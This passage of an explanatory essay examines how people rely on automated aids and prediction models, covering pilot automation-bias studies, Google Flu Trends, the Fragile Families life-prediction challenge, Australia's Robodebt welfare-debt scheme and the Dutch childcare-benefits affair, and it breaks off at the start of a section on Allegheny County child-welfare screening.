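Before a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, experimenters reminded pilots of five indicators, besides the warning message, of a real engine fire. During the flight, the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. According to Aviation Today, virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

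The pilots' stated rule was to look for other signs of fire. They did not argue that ignoring a real fire is worse than losing one engine for nothing, which weakens that defence of the shutdown. Many also remembered seeing signs of fire that had not been there. Accident investigators could mistake such a memory for proof that the pilot had checked.

Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this link only afterwards. Conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

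The form of the advice also matters. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. One aid indicated where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do about it. Compared with having no aid, pilots made better decisions with either aid when it was right and worse decisions when it was wrong. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action. This again could reflect either too much deference to the computer or a readiness to act, and the study doesn't show which.

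### An explanation based on attention

In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research and argued that missing an automated system's failures and following its bad advice have much the same cause. People with several tasks to do shift their attention from the tasks the automation handles to the ones it doesn't. As long as the automation works, this causes no harm, and they gradually check it less. Parasuraman and Manzey found this pattern in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not get rid of it.

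Their account fits an experiment that Parasuraman and other colleagues published in 1993. People caught nearly all the failures of an automated engine monitor when watching it was their only task, but missed many when they also had to steer and manage fuel. The account also fits Skitka's students, who had a joystick to attend to and could stop watching the gauges without having a high opinion of the aid. Attention can also wander while a person's eyes are still on a reading, which would explain why some people in the capsule experiments looked at the readings without taking them in. The account explains the pathologists less well, because they had clearly been paying attention.

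The same account suggests that rare failures are dangerous because a more reliable aid gives people fewer chances to learn that they need to check it. Manzey and colleagues found that a failure changed people's trust and checking more than a run of good performance did. This is encouraging for training, because an instructor can make an aid fail on purpose in a simulator.

### Leaving people the hardest part

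The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had anticipated much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on automated factories and power plants. She wrote that designers who consider people unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave people the tasks that are too hard to automate. Usually these tasks are watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited studies from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could watch a display for no more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy a number without noticing what it is.

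The students' sessions lasted about eight minutes and contained an event every 40 seconds on average, so that kind of boredom was not their problem. But the aid failed to flag an event only about once every 11 minutes, and those were the only events the students had to notice without a prompt.

The students' job was also much easier than a plant operator's in one respect, because a student who looked at the gauge knew at once whether the aid was wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that companies often install a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than a person can. The operator then cannot check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She called this "an impossible task", because if human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve it.

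Taking over is harder still, because manual skills fade without use. A once-expert operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again. When operators have to step in, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal. They also need time to work out what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but there isn't that much time in an emergency. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the early 1980s depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (Inside Science, 2014) reported a study suggesting that pilots who rely too heavily on automation can lose the thinking skills they need in unexpected situations.

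Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them regular practice in a simulator, rather than returning plants to manual control. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that quietly compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is out of control. Deliberately making the live system fail more often would keep operators alert, but she thought this would be a mistake because they would stop trusting the system. The best automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at dealing with problems.

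### Is "over-reliance" the right word?

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, object that words such as "over-reliance" and "complacency" suggest a careless person who trusts the machine too much. An employer who accepts that diagnosis will try to fix it with training and warnings. They describe three other ways in which an aid can make people miss things, using systems that highlight possible problems for a person to judge:

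- The person doesn't finish searching. An aid that highlights many harmless spots takes up time and concentration, leaving less for everything else.
- The person treats the absence of a highlight as evidence that a suspicious spot is harmless, although the designers meant the highlights only to draw attention.
- The person becomes less cautious about borderline cases, holding back a decision that they would have made alone until they see whether the aid agrees.

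A designer who makes the aid more sensitive to prevent misses will usually also produce more false highlights. These take time to examine, so the person may search less thoroughly and miss a real problem. This can happen even to someone who dislikes the aid and rejects every false highlight, and even in a case where the aid is right. More scepticism would not help, and might take up even more of the person's time. Alberdi and colleagues found that software for reading breast X-rays increased some readers' errors on some cases, including errors by readers who said they mistrusted it.

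The objection is a good one against saying that Skitka's students "overtrusted" their aid, since they underrated it. It has less force against over-reliance as a measured rate. The students followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and that can be measured without knowing what they thought of the aid. But the rate leaves out any error that an aid causes while its advice is correct, and it isn't enough to decide whether to retrain the person, reduce the number of false alarms or take away the joystick.

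## Forecasting flu and life outcomes from large data sets

The students in Skitka's experiment could immediately check their aid against a gauge that was always right. People can't check a forecast until the outcome is known, which may take a week for a flu estimate and six years for a child's school grades. Until then, they can judge the forecast only by the model's past record and how it was built.

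In *The End of Theory* (2008), Chris Anderson, then the editor of the magazine *Wired*, argued that if two things reliably go together, it hardly matters any more why they do. He wrote that scientists had relied on simplified models of the world because they had no choice, but companies with as much data as Google "don't have to settle for models at all". Two projects tested this idea. One used web searches to estimate flu, and the other used thousands of survey answers to predict what would happen to American families.

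### Fifty million candidate search terms

When the website Google Flu Trends launched in 2008, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took one to two weeks to publish the reports it collected from doctors on the share of patients with flu-like symptoms. Google Flu Trends was meant to estimate that share within about a day from web searches, since people often search when they feel ill.

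Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, described the method. They took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and worked out each one's weekly share of all searches in each of nine regions. Then they tested how well each query, on its own, could reproduce the CDC's figures:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + error

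P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, and Q is the query's share of searches. The logit of a share x is ln(x ÷ (1 − x)). A straight line fitted to logits never predicts a share below 0% or above 100%. β₀ and β₁ are the constants that give the best fit.

Each region had 128 weeks of data. The researchers fitted the line to 96 weeks, scored it on the other 32, and repeated this until they had tested it on every week once. With 50 million queries in nine regions, there were 450 million candidate models. They ranked the queries by average score and found that adding the top 45 together gave the best estimates. Over 42 later weeks they had set aside, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

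The selection used no knowledge of flu, yet all 45 queries were about flu or related illnesses, which seems to support Anderson. But 19 of the next 55 queries had nothing to do with flu, including some about high school basketball, and accuracy dropped steeply when the researchers added the 81st query, "oscar nominations". The basketball and Oscar seasons fall in winter, as flu season does. Critics have said the engineers removed such terms by hand, but in Ginsberg's account the cut-off at 45 excluded them automatically.

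With so many candidates, some matches are bound to be accidental. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that only one unrelated query in 100,000 happened to follow the CDC's figures closely enough to reach the top of the list. Out of 50 million, that would be 500 queries, more than ten times as many as the model used. The queries were compared with only 1,152 weekly figures, 128 for each region. Those figures were not independent, because one week's flu is much like the last week's and the regions tend to have flu at about the same time, and the whole period covered only four winters.

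Requiring a query to do well in all nine regions removed many chance matches, but not queries that peak everywhere in winter. The final test couldn't remove those either, because the winter of 2007–08 also had an ordinary flu season. A model that partly tracked flu and partly tracked the time of year could therefore still reach a correlation of 0.97. In 2009 a new strain, H1N1, caused a pandemic outside the usual season, and Flu Trends missed it.

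### Old official figures did better

Google revised the model later that year, and the new version overestimated flu instead of underestimating it. Between August 2011 and September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season, and in early 2013 *Nature* reported that they were more than double the CDC's figures.

Adjusting the CDC's most recent published figures for the time of year was always a much simpler way to forecast flu.

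| Method | Average error in the estimated percentage of doctor visits |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Older CDC figures and the time of year | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

Even CDC figures that were three weeks old gave a more accurate estimate of current flu levels than Google did. But adding Google's estimates to the CDC's figures (last row) cut the error by a further quarter, so the searches contained information that the official figures lacked.

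The overestimates probably arose because Google kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could increase the number of flu searches without any increase in flu. The relation between searches and illness had shifted, but the formula stayed the same. News coverage of a bad flu season may have led healthy people to search for flu, but that can't explain two years of overestimates. Outsiders could not confirm that the search engine changes were the cause, because Google never published the 45 search terms it used.

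The CDC had kept collecting its own data, so the mistake was visible within weeks. It was also easy to correct, since one week's error predicted the next. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned that the system was no replacement for official surveillance and that public panic could inflate its estimates. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Twitter*, a reply to other researchers, that the problems of Flu Trends are not inherent to big data. That seems right, but the episode counts against Anderson's stronger claim, because Flu Trends always depended on the official figures. Its developers used them to choose which searches to track, and comparison with them later showed that its estimates were wrong.

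Google stopped publishing its flu estimates in 2015. Flu forecasting in the United States has since come to rely on combining many models and comparing them with a simple one. In FluSight, a CDC project that grew out of a 2013 contest, teams submit weekly forecasts of hospital admissions and the CDC merges them into one. Sarabeth Mathis and colleagues reported in 2024 that in the 2021–22 season only 6 of 23 models beat a baseline that repeats the latest figure, and 12 of 18 did the next season. The merged forecast ranked second in the first season and fifth in the next. In 2025 Google described an AI system that writes and tests its own forecasting programs. On past data, 14 of those programs, which also relied on official counts, beat the CDC's merged forecast for Covid-19 admissions.

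### The Fragile Families Challenge

Predicting one person's life is harder than forecasting flu, which comes back every year and requires only an average over many people. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports an unusually thorough attempt to predict individual lives.

Their data came from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the families at the birth and when the child was one, three, five and nine, and had also questioned teachers, tested the children and observed their homes. The organisers released 12,942 variables on 4,242 families and invited anyone to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's perseverance ("grit"), the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted,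 whether the main carer had been laid off, and whether the main carer had taken part in job training. Entrants saw the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers withheld the rest and used them to score 160 teams.

The measure was R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of squared errors from guessing the average for everyone)

A perfect model scores 1, one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because the score is based on squared errors, 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than if the team had guessed the average every time (√0.8 ≈ 0.89). A score of 0.05 means it was less than 3% smaller.

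For comparison, an expert had picked four variables for an ordinary regression: the mother's race or ethnicity, her education, her marital status at the birth, and the outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. This simple model did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many others. Complex models had little advantage over it, much as experts had little advantage over simple rules in the studies by Meehl and Dawes.

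The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. The teams also failed on the same families, such as those that were evicted or had a child with unusually high or low grades.

A model with a low R² can still be useful. Suppose a model labels 100 of 1,000 families high-risk, and 24 of those 100 are evicted, along with 36 of the other 900. The high-risk families are six times as likely to be evicted as the rest, which would help a charity decide where to offer rent advice. Yet if the model gives each group its true rate, 24% or 4%, its R² is only 0.06. The same model would be a poor basis for a decision that depends on knowing what will happen to a particular family, because 76 of the 100 high-risk families keep their homes and 36 of the 60 evictions are among the other 900.

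Salganik and colleagues advised policymakers to check whether a complex model predicts better than a simple model or an expert before adopting it. The Challenge did not test whether a social worker who knew the families could have outperformed the models, so its results are not a reason to prefer human judgment.

Sara McLanahan, who helped run both the survey and the Challenge, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories "are missing some important variables", and that it was too early to know which.

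### What the families said

To find out, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families about the child's life up to the present. They chose many children whose grades were far above or below what the Challenge's best model had predicted. The lead interviewer knew neither the child's actual grades nor the predicted ones.

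Some of the causes the researchers heard about came too late for any model to use. A girl they call Bella had a stable and happy childhood. After the survey at age nine, her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles, who attended school online, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. During the term in which his grades were measured, he had been working in the basement, where he played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered.

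Other causes were already present by age nine, but the survey missed them. When Lola was small and her mother was caught up in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning. Lola's grade point average was 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. Hennessey answered on the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options, but they fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out. Her average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71. The prediction was too high because the survey data did not distinguish her from other children who gave the same answer.

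The stories are persuasive, but almost any life can be explained in hindsight. Interviews with forty families cannot show how much of the error each cause produced, and many children may have lost a parent without their grades suffering. The interviews are more useful as illustrations of a general point about error, which Lundberg and colleagues state precisely.

Call two children identical if every recorded variable is the same for both. The best possible prediction for a child is then the average outcome of all the children identical to them. A model's expected squared error has two parts:

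prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is how much identical children differ from their own average. Learning error is how far the model's prediction is from that average. In symbols, where X is the recorded variables, Y the outcome and f(X) the prediction:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

For example, suppose four children are identical in the data but have grade averages of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and there are no others like them. Their mean is 3, and their squared distances from it average 0.5, which is the irreducible error. If a model predicts 3.2 for all of them, it adds a learning error of 0.2², or 0.04, for a total of 0.54. A better method, or more families to learn from, could move the prediction towards 3 but could never bring the error below 0.5.

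A new survey question could lower the irreducible error. Suppose the researchers also ask whether a neighbour helps out, and the answers separate the children with 2 and 3 from those with 3 and 4. The best predictions become 2.5 and 3.5, and the irreducible error falls to 0.25. So the error is irreducible only for a particular set of variables, and other variables might still predict the rest.

A data set can grow by adding people, which reduces learning error but not irreducible error, or by adding variables, which reduces irreducible error but can make learning harder. Learning can get harder because each added variable divides the same people into smaller groups. If all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, there would be far more possible sets of answers than people who have ever lived, so hardly any child would have the same answers as another child the model could learn from.

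Lundberg and colleagues could not say how the Challenge's error was divided between the two. They also did not find a few extra questions that would have made a large difference across the 40 families.

### Other outcomes, and whole countries

The Challenge's poor results probably weren't just due to its organisers happening to pick six hard outcomes. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, predicted 484 outcomes from the same survey, fitting up to 15,160 models to each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

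A few outcomes were much easier to predict. The score was 0.63 for whether the child's parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. But complicated methods added little even for the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median score was 0.35 and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.06. The gain for height was larger, at 0.29 over a model that used only the child's sex, but it disappeared when the researchers added one more variable to the simple model, the child's height compared with others at age nine.

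Another objection is that a few thousand families are too small a sample. Denmark keeps registers of the jobs, pay, addresses and hospital visits of about six million people. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, used these registers to build life2vec, a model that treats a life as a text. Each event, such as a month's salary or a diagnosis, becomes a short sentence in an artificial vocabulary. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then learns which events tend to occur together. The researchers adapted the model to particular predictions and presented it as an answer to the Challenge. They wrote that with such detailed data "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible".

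The main test of life2vec was predicting whether people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. On a correlation-like measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.41, 11% better than rival models on the same data. A press release from the Technical University of Denmark, *Artificial intelligence can predict events in people's lives* (2023), described this as predicting the "time of death with high accuracy". The model did not predict when anyone would die, and 0.41 is well short of perfect. Of five deaths among people in or near the group it had rated very likely to survive, two were accidents. It scored much lower on ten personality questions, and on one of them it was not clearly better than chance.

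Adding more kinds of records improved the predictions of death, as one would expect if each kind reduced irreducible error. But this result does not show that life2vec would have won the Challenge, because the two projects predicted different outcomes (death in middle-aged Danes and school grades in American cities) and scored them on different scales.

A later contest in the Netherlands put the approach to a more direct test. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*, data, asked 147 researchers to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some worked with a survey that had known outcomes for fewer than 1,000 people in the training data. Others used national registers, with about four million people to learn from. The organisers scored the entries by F1:

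F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of people who had a child among those the model predicted would have one, and recall is the share of people the model correctly identified among all those who had a child.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model using registers | 55% | 64% | 0.59 |
| Best model using the survey | 91% | 66% | 0.76 |

Both winners used decision trees, a well-established method. A version of life2vec and a large language model, each adapted to the Dutch registers, scored 0.57. Unlike in the Challenge, the best models did far better than a basic demographic one, with about three times its F1. But the survey includes whether people want a child and how soon, and the registers' four million records did not make up for lacking this information. A model that used only these answers scored 0.64 on the survey, and most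 of the survey entries failed to beat it.

Births were rarer among the people the registers cover, which lowers F1 and slightly biases the comparison against the registers. When Sivak and colleagues corrected for this, the survey's lead shrank to between 0.04 and 0.09. When they tested both models on the same people, the register model still made larger errors.

This is the clearest evidence against Anderson's claim. Intentions are central to demographers' theories, which is a good reason to ask people about theirs. An algorithm can discover that the answers predict births only if someone has asked the question. Officials in Vietnam had also found it easier to record what happened to villagers than what the villagers wanted.

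### How high is the ceiling?

The errors in the Dutch contest probably came from limits in what the registers record. The register model improved very little beyond about 100,000 people, so adding more people would hardly have helped. Very different methods reached similar scores, and combining the methods gained nothing. Combining the two data sources did help, raising F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 for the people who appeared in both.

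To estimate how much better a model could ever do, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which everyone's age, partnership and wishes are known and nobody changes their mind. The only things left to chance are how many months a couple takes to conceive, whether the pregnancy lasts, and whether contraception fails. Even then, the best possible F1 score for the register population would be between 0.88 and 0.96, depending mostly on how many births come from failed contraception.

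That range is an estimate of chance under certain assumptions. Real couples also separate, fall ill and change their plans, so the true ceiling may be lower. But genetic or medical data might predict some of what the simulation treats as luck, which would raise the ceiling. The gap between 0.59 and 0.88 shows that the limit on predictions from a data set can be far below any limit set by biology, but the data needed to close that gap may be impossible to collect.

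The Dutch entries date from 2024, and Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods, so newer AI may do better on both tasks. Several recent projects turn life records into ordinary sentences and give them to a language model already trained on other text. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) does this to predict house moves. *LifeSentence* (2026) does it with surveys, which are too small to train a model like life2vec from scratch. If that earlier training has already captured how lives tend to go, the model could learn more from a few thousand families than the Challenge's entrants did, which would reduce learning error. The model would still need data showing that Charles was in the basement to predict his grades.

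## Robodebt: Australia's automated welfare debts

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used annual tax records to estimate what people on benefits had earned in particular fortnights. It had no record of those fortnightly earnings, and it relied on estimates instead of using its legal powers to ask employers. It then demanded money from people whose estimated earnings looked too high for the benefits they had received.

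The scheme became known as Robodebt. The government later conceded that the scheme had no legal basis, refunded the money and cancelled the debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, followed. In its report, its head, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces the report's overview.

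### Dividing by 26

Australian benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, so that people got help when they were earning little. Recipients declared this income themselves. Employers told the tax office what they had paid each person, but only as a total for a period, which could be the whole financial year. Robodebt compared the two figures. If they did not match and the person did not explain why, it spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period.

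Suppose a person earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing in the other 13, when they draw benefits. They correctly declare no income. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages out as:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

So the person seems to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. To put a figure on the debt, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. (These rates are invented.) Someone earning A$1,000 should get only A$50, an apparent overpayment of A$450:

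13 × A$450 = A$5,850

The department also added a 10% penalty, which it called a recovery fee, making A$6,435. The person owes nothing.

Suppose a second person earns the same wages but receives benefits only during the 13 fortnights of work and declares no income. This person does owe money.

| | Lost the job, then claimed | Claimed while working |
|---|---|---|
| Real income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$2,000 |
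| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Calculated debt, before the penalty | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| True debt | A$0 | A$6,500 |

These two people look the same in the data, like the children who gave identical survey answers. Even a better algorithm could not tell them apart without information from a payslip.

Exact dates from the employer would also have prevented the first person's debt, because the computer averaged over whatever period the employer gave. But employers only had to give the financial year.

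Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explained on Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to do so, particularly students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The unusual loan applicants described earlier were a small minority, but irregular income is normal among people who move on and off benefits, and applying a single rule to all of them repeated the same error.

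### Proving that you owe nothing

Human Services had compared its records with the tax office's for years. It used mismatches to pick about 20,000 files a year that were especially likely to contain an overpayment. A compliance officer then checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide details. According to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on its investigation into six people involved in Robodebt, officers sometimes averaged a person's income as a last resort, when they could not find enough information.

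Robodebt's planners wanted to review 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, and the savings depended on using very few staff. After pilots in 2015, the online system went into full use in September 2016, and the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of cases its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

Robodebt shifted the burden of proof from the department to the people it said it had overpaid. They had to document earnings up to five years old, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. The department could have compelled employers to hand over the documents, as Schneider points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but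 it left this work to the people least able to do it.

If someone did not reply, the computer averaged their income. In the pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact, and many letters went to old addresses. Some people who did reply confirmed their annual total online because it was correct, with no warning that the computer would then average it. By late January 2017, according to the department's figures, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

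Deanna Amato's case shows how the department could pursue a debt without the person knowing. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) says the department sent letters to her old address, raised a debt of A$2,754 against her with a penalty, and seized her tax refund. After she went to court, the department cut the debt to A$1.48, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database.

The department left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a whistleblower alleged that officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence that people or their employers had already provided. Even a legal duty of human oversight would do little good under such a rule.

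### Five years of warnings

The first legal warning came in late 2014, before the scheme existed. Lawyers at Social Services, the separate department responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with that law. The department's policy staff added that the debts might be wrong. Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, a compliance official at Human Services, expressed reservations about the lack of testing.

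In February 2015 ministers received a briefing that said the plan would need new legislation. Parliament would have had to change the rules for benefits people had received years earlier, and the Royal Commission thought such a law would certainly have met opposition. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging. It stated that no legislation was needed and that the method of assessing income would not change. Cabinet's budget committee approved it on 25 March.

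The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, had said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Managers at Human Services measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved. Like the tons of bombs that the air force counted in Vietnam, these figures rose whether or not the scheme was working, because false debts also counted as savings. The Royal Commission called the pilot results alarming because they implied about 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. Yet briefings to the minister in 2016 reported unprecedented success and left out the staff's concerns.

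By January 2017 newspapers had reported many demonstrably wrong debts and a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, began an inquiry. Social Services sent him new in-house legal advice that the government could use averaging as a last resort. The advice cited no statute or case. That month Mark Gladman, a lawyer at Human Services, told a colleague that the argument for averaging was "weak", according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, Social Services gave him the 2014 warning and falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to deal with it.

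In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. The A$5,850 debt in the example is accurate in that sense too. Ministers and officials cited the Ombudsman's report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

People could also challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services could have appealed to settle the question, but instead it recalculated only the debts the tribunal told it to and kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the manager of the department's appeals branch had not read the key ruling and said that nobody could read all 13,000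 decisions the tribunal made each year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* notes that 114 other tribunal decisions accepted averaging, but the Royal Commission found that they had not considered the relevant law.

In August 2018 an outside law firm told Social Services in draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but Social Services never asked for a final version. Human Services asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, only after two recipients, one of them Amato, had gone to the Federal Court. The Solicitor-General confirmed in September 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on it that November and conceded Amato's case.

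### The bill

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. These are the latest official totals, from the Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

In 2020 the government promised to refund this money and cancel the unpaid debts, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised. A class action brought another A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants had not seen. The claimants sought more compensation, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent. On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach approved a further A$475 million.

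People who lost money to an averaged debt can take a fixed payment of A$1,750 or apply for an individual assessment, which may bring them more. Those who never paid, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. About 116,000 people had registered by March 2026. The administrators expect to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individually assessed ones by July 2028. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports plans for a law to stop the payments from counting as income, since counting them could reduce people's benefits.

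### Did officials believe the numbers?

In one respect officials probably did trust the data too much. They found hundreds of thousands of mismatches and assumed there were as many debts. But a mismatch is not necessarily an overpayment, and officers had already reviewed the most suspicious files for each year and probably recovered most of the money. The savings fell far short of the forecasts, which suggests some people had believed the debts were real, although high forecasts also helped win support for the scheme.

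The National Anti-Corruption Commission also found some honest error. It accepted that two of the designers, Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, saw no difference in principle between the old and new averaging. Both were a last resort, but officers had looked for better evidence before averaging, while the computer averaged because nobody had replied. The investigators blamed "profound ignorance" of social security law in the branch that designed the scheme. SBS reported evidence that Human Services sought legal advice three times in 2015 without explicitly asking whether averaging was lawful, which could reflect either ignorance or a wish to avoid the answer.

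Other conduct is hard to explain as overtrust. The investigators found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, deliberately misled Social Services in 2015 by telling its staff that the scheme would not involve averaging, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, deliberately misled the Ombudsman in 2017. They classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct. They cleared the other four people, including Morrison and the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, of corruption, but agreed that there had been serious maladministration.

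The two inquiries disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission thought he should have asked why the need for legislation had disappeared within weeks. The corruption investigators thought a minister with 51 budget proposals could rely on his department's assurance.

When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the first settlement in 2021, he wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but that it would be harder to prove they knew the scheme was unlawful. He thought a "stuff-up" was usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. He had not seen the documents that came out later. Beach, who had the Royal Commission's report, thought the case for deliberate or reckless wrongdoing was stronger from 2017 onwards, but no court has decided the question because the parties settled.

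Officials' decisions in 2015 could reflect overtrust, ignorance of the law or the wish for savings, and these are difficult to separate. Overtrust is a poor explanation for what senior officials did from early 2017, because newspapers had reported wrong debts, tribunals had issued adverse rulings, and the officials repeatedly avoided getting a clear answer about the law. Robodebt was also not automation bias in the usual sense, because in most cases its designers had removed officials' job of weighing the computer's output against other evidence.

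The corruption investigators thought competent independent legal advice would very probably have stopped the scheme before Cabinet approved it. The government has since changed its budget rules so that such proposals must include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, which for Robodebt would have required knowing only that the computer divided annual income by 26.

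### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

A learned model is harder to inspect. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used one to choose which childcare benefit claims its officials should check. The model was trained on past claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and one of its factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the claims with the highest scores, but the system did not show them why a score was high (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). Parents then had to prove they were entitled to the money. For small errors, such as failing to show they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority could reclaim a whole year's benefit. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

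Robodebt's formula produced the false debts, whereas the Dutch model only picked people to investigate. Many Dutch victims came under suspicion in other ways, for instance through a childminding agency that the authority suspected of fraud. Dutch officials made the ruinous demands by applying a harsh reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Using payslips instead of averages would have prevented most of Robodebt's false debts. Picking Dutch families at random would have ended the discrimination in the model's choices, but those selected would have faced the same demands.

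## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, where staff overrode a faulty score

Robodebt's designers removed the step in which officials weighed the computer's output against other evidence. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, staff who answer calls about possible child neglect still weighed the evidence themselves after the county gave them a risk score in August 2016. Over the next 17 months, a software fault made some scores wrong, and staff followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones.

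### What the score predicts

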